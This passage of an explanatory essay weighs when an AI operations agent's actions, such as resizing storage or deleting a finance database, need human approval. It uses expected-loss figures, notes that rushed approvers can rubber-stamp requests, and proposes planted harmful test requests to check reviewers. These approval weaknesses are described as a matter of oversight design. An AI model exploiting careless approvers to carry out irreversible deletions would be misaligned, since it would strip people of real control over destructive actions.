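AWS doesn't let its agent delete anything, so here too a person has to act, but they may not think about the deletion first. Where possible, the agent explains how to do the job by hand. Someone in a hurry could follow those instructions as carelessly as they might click Approve. The deletion would also run with that person's own permissions, which may be broader than the agent's.

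Microsoft's advice to switch consistently approved actions to Autonomous after two to four weeks also reduces the queue. This works well for restarts but is risky for permanent changes, because a few weeks provide too little evidence. If a person approves 60 deletions and all prove harmless, the true rate of harmful deletions could still be as high as 5%. If each harmful deletion costs $100,000 and there is no other check, the expected loss is up to $5,000 per deletion.

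A company can test whether owners still read the requests by occasionally inserting a harmful one that will not run, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the owners miss most of these, the company shouldn't count on their approval to stop a real mistake.

### The storage plan

The storage agent's two resizes don't need a person's approval. If the servers run only internal tools, a rule can allow the change as long as enough free disk space remains. If they take customers' orders, a full disk could stop sales, so the agent should resize one server at a time.

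The deletion, as the agent proposed it, needs a person's approval. There is only one database, its last verified backup is forty days old, and no measurement would show the harm before the next finance report. If an AI reviewer catches 19% of such mistakes, the data is worth $100,000, and there is a 2% chance that somebody will need the data, the expected loss is $1,620.

If a fresh backup restores successfully 99% of the time, the expected loss falls to about $16, plus the trouble of restoring the data. A careful review is worth its cost only when the expected loss is at least $34, so the agent can begin retiring the database in stages without asking anyone.

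A person still has to decide when to destroy the last backup. The company should ask the finance manager, who may never have heard of the agent or its task. The request could say that the database held finance records and that nobody has used it since a certain date, then ask which reports or audits might still need the data and for how long. The manager could also set the retention period for finance's other databases, to avoid deciding again for each one. If the manager doesn't reply, the company should keep the backup and pay for the storage.
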